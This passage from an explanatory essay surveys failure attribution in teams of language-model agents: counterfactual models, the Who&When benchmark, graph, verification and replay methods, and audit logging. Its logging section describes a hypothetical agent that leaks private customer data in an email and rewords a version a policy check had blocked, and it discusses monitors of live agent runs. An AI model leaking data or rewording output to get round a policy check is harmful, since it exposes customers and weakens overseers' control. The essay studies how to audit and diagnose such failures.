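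No data support these numbers over others that satisfy the same condition. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, object that many researchers simply assume a Gumbel-max model, which can lead to invalid conclusions. A full description of the luck at one step specifies the next state for every pair of state and action. With 100 states and four actions, there are 100⁴⁰⁰, or 10⁸⁰⁰, such descriptions, and any probability distribution over them that reproduces the 400 known distributions could be the right one. Somebody has to choose one of these distributions before Triantafyllou and Radanovic's program can sample contexts that fit an observed history.

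Lally and colleagues instead derive formulas for the lowest and highest probability that any compatible model allows. Without further assumptions, these bounds are often as wide as 0 to 1. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) warns that loose bounds compound over several steps. For example, if we know only that each of ten steps would have gone well with probability between 0.8 and 1, the probability that all ten would have gone well is between 0.11 and 1.

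Lally and colleagues therefore assume counterfactual stability and a second condition. The second condition says that the outcome that occurred can't be less likely in the counterfactual case than it would ordinarily be, and the other outcomes that could have occurred can't be more likely. For the patient in the table, the two conditions together rule out getting worse and limit the probability of death to 0.5. The method also gives each estimated probability a range to allow for errors. It then searches for the smallest set of changed actions that would have led to a good enough result under every model that fits. This is a sensible way to avoid blaming a doctor because of an arbitrary choice of equations, although it still relies on the two conditions.

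### Experts, records, choices and language models

Experts are the natural source for assumptions that no data can test, such as whether a drug ever kills. They can also replace many table entries with one general rule, as the axiom about factories and fish did. But a rule can fail in cases the expert didn't foresee. For example, the axiom that a fragile object breaks when a robot drops it gives the wrong answer if there is a cushion on the floor.

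Records of past behaviour contain cases that no expert thought of, and programs can turn these records into probabilities, as Hammond and Belle's circuits do. The records are less reliable for rare combinations of actions, and they do not show which actions an agent could have taken but never did.

We can infer people's values from their choices only if we know or assume what they believed. Suppose a driver does not brake when the risk of a crash is 10 per cent, and he values avoiding the delay from braking at 1 unit. If he knew the risk, he must have valued avoiding the crash at less than 10 units. But he may have valued it at 50 units and thought that the risk was below 2 per cent. The choice alone can't show whether he was callous or mistaken about the risk. Hammond and Belle's program avoids this ambiguity by assuming that people's beliefs matched the frequencies in its data.

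Language models are the newest source. They can read a description or a log in ordinary language and draft a causal model of it in minutes, even if nobody has written axioms for the situation. Researchers have tested this on records of teams of language-model agents, where one agent might plan, another search the web and a third write the answer.

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) has a language model draft two graphs of a failed run. The model first works out how the messages pair up, for example which tool result answers which request, and marks every place where a step uses something from an earlier one. It then looks for steps that may have broken the task's requirements and traces where each suspected error came from and which later steps adopted or corrected it. In one run, a team of agents had to count the films that appear in two top-ten lists. At step 12, a web-browsing agent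 retrieved a table with *Demon Slayer* in tenth place. At step 16, an assistant compared the lists but left that film out, and at step 19 the team answered "five". The graph links the three steps, and the program correctly picks step 16 as the error.

Graphs like these can help a program find the step that caused a failure. In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) compared their graph-based method with a version in which the language model picked suspicious steps directly. The graphs raised the share of correctly identified steps from 19 to 33 per cent on one set of failed runs and from 29 to 50 per cent on another. They scored only the final answers, so the quality of the graphs is unknown.

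They also describe typical problems. A step that passes on an error, or the final step where it becomes visible, can be mistaken for the step that introduced it. The drafts sometimes omit even an obvious link between an instruction and the reply to it, so Liao and colleagues add those links by a fixed rule. The method covers only two patterns, errors that spread and loops in which agents repeat themselves, so it may miss other kinds of failure.

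### Finding the faulty step in a team of agents

Both methods use the benchmark Who&When, which Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* It contains 184 failures from 127 teams of language-model agents trying to answer real-world questions. An algorithm assembled 126 of the teams, and people designed the other by hand. The task is to name the responsible agent and the decisive error, which is the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success.

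Three experts spent a total of 84 hours labelling the failures, about 27 minutes for each failure. They had to follow each agent's reasoning and sometimes visit the websites it had used, to see whether the information was missing or the agent had overlooked it. Each expert was unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their labels, and they discussed these cases until they agreed.

Zhang and colleagues then tested GPT-4o as a judge in three ways. They had it read the whole log at once, go through the log step by step until it found a mistake, or repeatedly choose which half of the log contained the mistake. The table compares these methods with later ones.

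| Method | Judge | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once (2025) | GPT-4o | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Step by step (2025) | GPT-4o | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeated halving, rerun in 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 54.9% | 31.5% |
| Liao and colleagues (2026) | GPT-4o | 69.0% | 44.6% |
| Deng and colleagues (2026) | GLM-5.2 | 72.3% | 52.7% |

The comparison is approximate because the 2025 figures give equal weight to the two kinds of team, and to tests with and without the correct answer to the question, while the other figures weight every failure equally. Random guessing would find the right step about 12 per cent of the time on the 2025 weighting, so reading the whole log at once was worse than guessing. Accuracy has risen a great deal since then, through both better judges and better methods, but the best method in the table still identifies the wrong step in nearly half of cases.

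Results look better on a larger benchmark, Who&When Pro. *ReCast* (2026) explains that the benchmark's 12,326 failures began as successful runs. The designers inserted one error into each run and kept only those that then failed, so they know what caused each failure. On 300 of these runs, Deng and colleagues' method found the exact step with the error 80.3 per cent of the time.

However, inserted errors can leave traces that reveal them. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple word-counting classifier that can't check a step against the rest of the run. In the two systems that record the agents' reasoning, it found 95 and 100 per cent of the errors. In one of them, the written reasoning also stopped right after the error in 310 of 311 runs. Language models trained on those runs reached at least 99.7 per cent accuracy, but lost between 31 and 99 percentage points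 when Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the later steps. Judges without this training lost at most 9 points.

Natural failures are therefore a better test than inserted ones. In another of Xu and Gao's tests, a word-counting classifier found 66 per cent of inserted errors and 20 per cent of natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48 per cent of inserted errors and 55 per cent of natural ones. Which method looks best can thus depend on the mix of failures in the benchmark.

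*VerifyMAS* (Qiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) instead starts with a list of error types. For each type, the program prompts a language model to judge whether the full log supports, contradicts or leaves open a claim such as "An agent deviated from the specified task requirements". It prompts for the responsible agent only if the log supports the claim. This should help with errors that no single message reveals, such as two agents working from different assumptions.

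On Who&When, the method raised GPT-4.1's F1 score for naming the type of error from 7.0 to 13.1, and its score for naming both the agent and the error from 3.4 to 5.1. (F1 goes up to 100 and is high only if most of the proposed answers are right and few right ones are missing.) These scores are still very low. For naming the agent alone, GPT-4.1's score barely changed and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 55.6 to 43.3. Qiao and colleagues do not report how often the method finds the right step, so the table above can't include it. On their other benchmark, Aegis, GPT-4.1 with the method scored 49.5 for naming the agent. Xu and Gao got 49.2 on 600 Aegis conversations by blaming every agent every time, though the two tests may not have used the same conversations.

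### Replaying the run

All of these scores measure agreement with a label. The experts who labelled Who&When read the log to judge what a correction would have changed, and the dataset's definition generously assumes that the agents would have acted correctly after the corrected step. But if an agent fetches the wrong table and its teammate would have misread the right one, correcting the first error would not have saved the run.

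A computer system can avoid the assumption by running the alternative. Canale and Soulis (2026) did this in *ReplayRCA*, using a simulated office of an online shop where agents issue refunds, cancel orders and correct stock records. A language model reads a failed run, names one step and proposes a different action. The program restores the office to its state just before that step, carries out the new action and lets the original agent continue on its own. It does this five times with the new action, then five times with the original one. The score is the first success rate minus the second, which accounts for the chance that an agent succeeds on a second attempt by luck.

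On 62 failures, the best of 13 models raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points, and there were five failures that no model repaired. The ranking of the models means little, because no difference between two models remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Canale and Soulis point out that a repair may work even if it isn't made at the earliest cause. If an agent misreads a refund policy at step 10 and pays out the wrong amount at step 40, a repair at either step can correct the error.

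A replay can be inaccurate if the saved state it starts from is incomplete. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) saved 24 states of a test environment whose tools fail at random, then continued the run from each saved state with the same fixed policy. When tools failed 5 per cent of the time, 9 of the 24 replays differed from the original run, and at 20 per cent, 20 did. Replays from the same state always agreed with one another, so comparing them would not have revealed the problem. The saved states omitted the current position in the computer's sequence of random numbers. Once this was saved too, every replay matched the original. The final result of the task was the same in every case, and no language model was used, so the experiment does not show how often such errors would change a diagnosis.

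The missing part of the context is the randomness, which a hospital can never record. In software, an investigator who saves it can find out what would have happened in the same run without assuming a Gumbel-max model. This may not work for the agents themselves if they are language models, because companies that offer these models over the internet often can't guarantee the same output twice for the same input.

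### What the logs leave out

Outside a laboratory, investigators often have to rely on whatever the system recorded. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Auditable Agents* that these logs are usually inadequate. They describe a company's agent that reads customer records and sends an email that discloses private information. The log may show that the agent queried a database but not what it requested or what the database returned. It may show the email but not that a policy check blocked an earlier version, that the agent reworded it, or that a person approved the second attempt.

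Logs also tend to omit the chain of delegation. If one agent hands a task to another, which picks a third-party tool, the log may contain only the final call. Very few systems protect their records against later changes, so even a complete log may be unreliable evidence.

These gaps affect several of the five kinds of information that a model of responsibility needs. Nobody can tell what the agent knew if the log omits the returned data, or which actions were open to it if the log omits blocked attempts and approvals. Nian and colleagues prove that if a rule requires approval before an action and the log has no field for approvals, nobody can determine from the log whether the agent broke the rule, however many other events were recorded. Better records need not slow a system down much. In their test, checking each action before it ran and writing a tamper-evident record added a median of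 8.3 milliseconds.

### From a faulty step to a responsible agent

Calling an error decisive is a claim about causes. Judging moral responsibility also requires asking what the agent could have known and what it would have had to give up to act better. The assistant that left out *Demon Slayer* had the correct table. Suppose instead that the table was wrong and the assistant had every reason to trust it. Correcting the table at step 12 would still have made the run succeed, but the agent that retrieved it had no reason to expect a wrong answer, so δ is close to 0.

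Canale and Soulis also had five models watch runs as they happened, without knowing which would fail. Each model could intervene at most once, before an irreversible action. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at explaining failures afterwards and the worst at preventing them. It scored 14.5 points lower on the live task than when explaining the same runs afterwards, although the live task also gave it fewer places to intervene. If a capable observer misses an error while it is happening, that is some reason to excuse an agent who missed it too.

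Naming only the earliest decisive error also leaves out other people and agents who are responsible. If a checker had approved the count of five films without looking at the table, a proper check would also have prevented the failure. The checker and the assistant would both be passively responsible, but Who&When would name only the assistant. It labels only agents in the team. If a company knowingly gave the team an out-of-date database, Who&When would still label one of the agents' steps.
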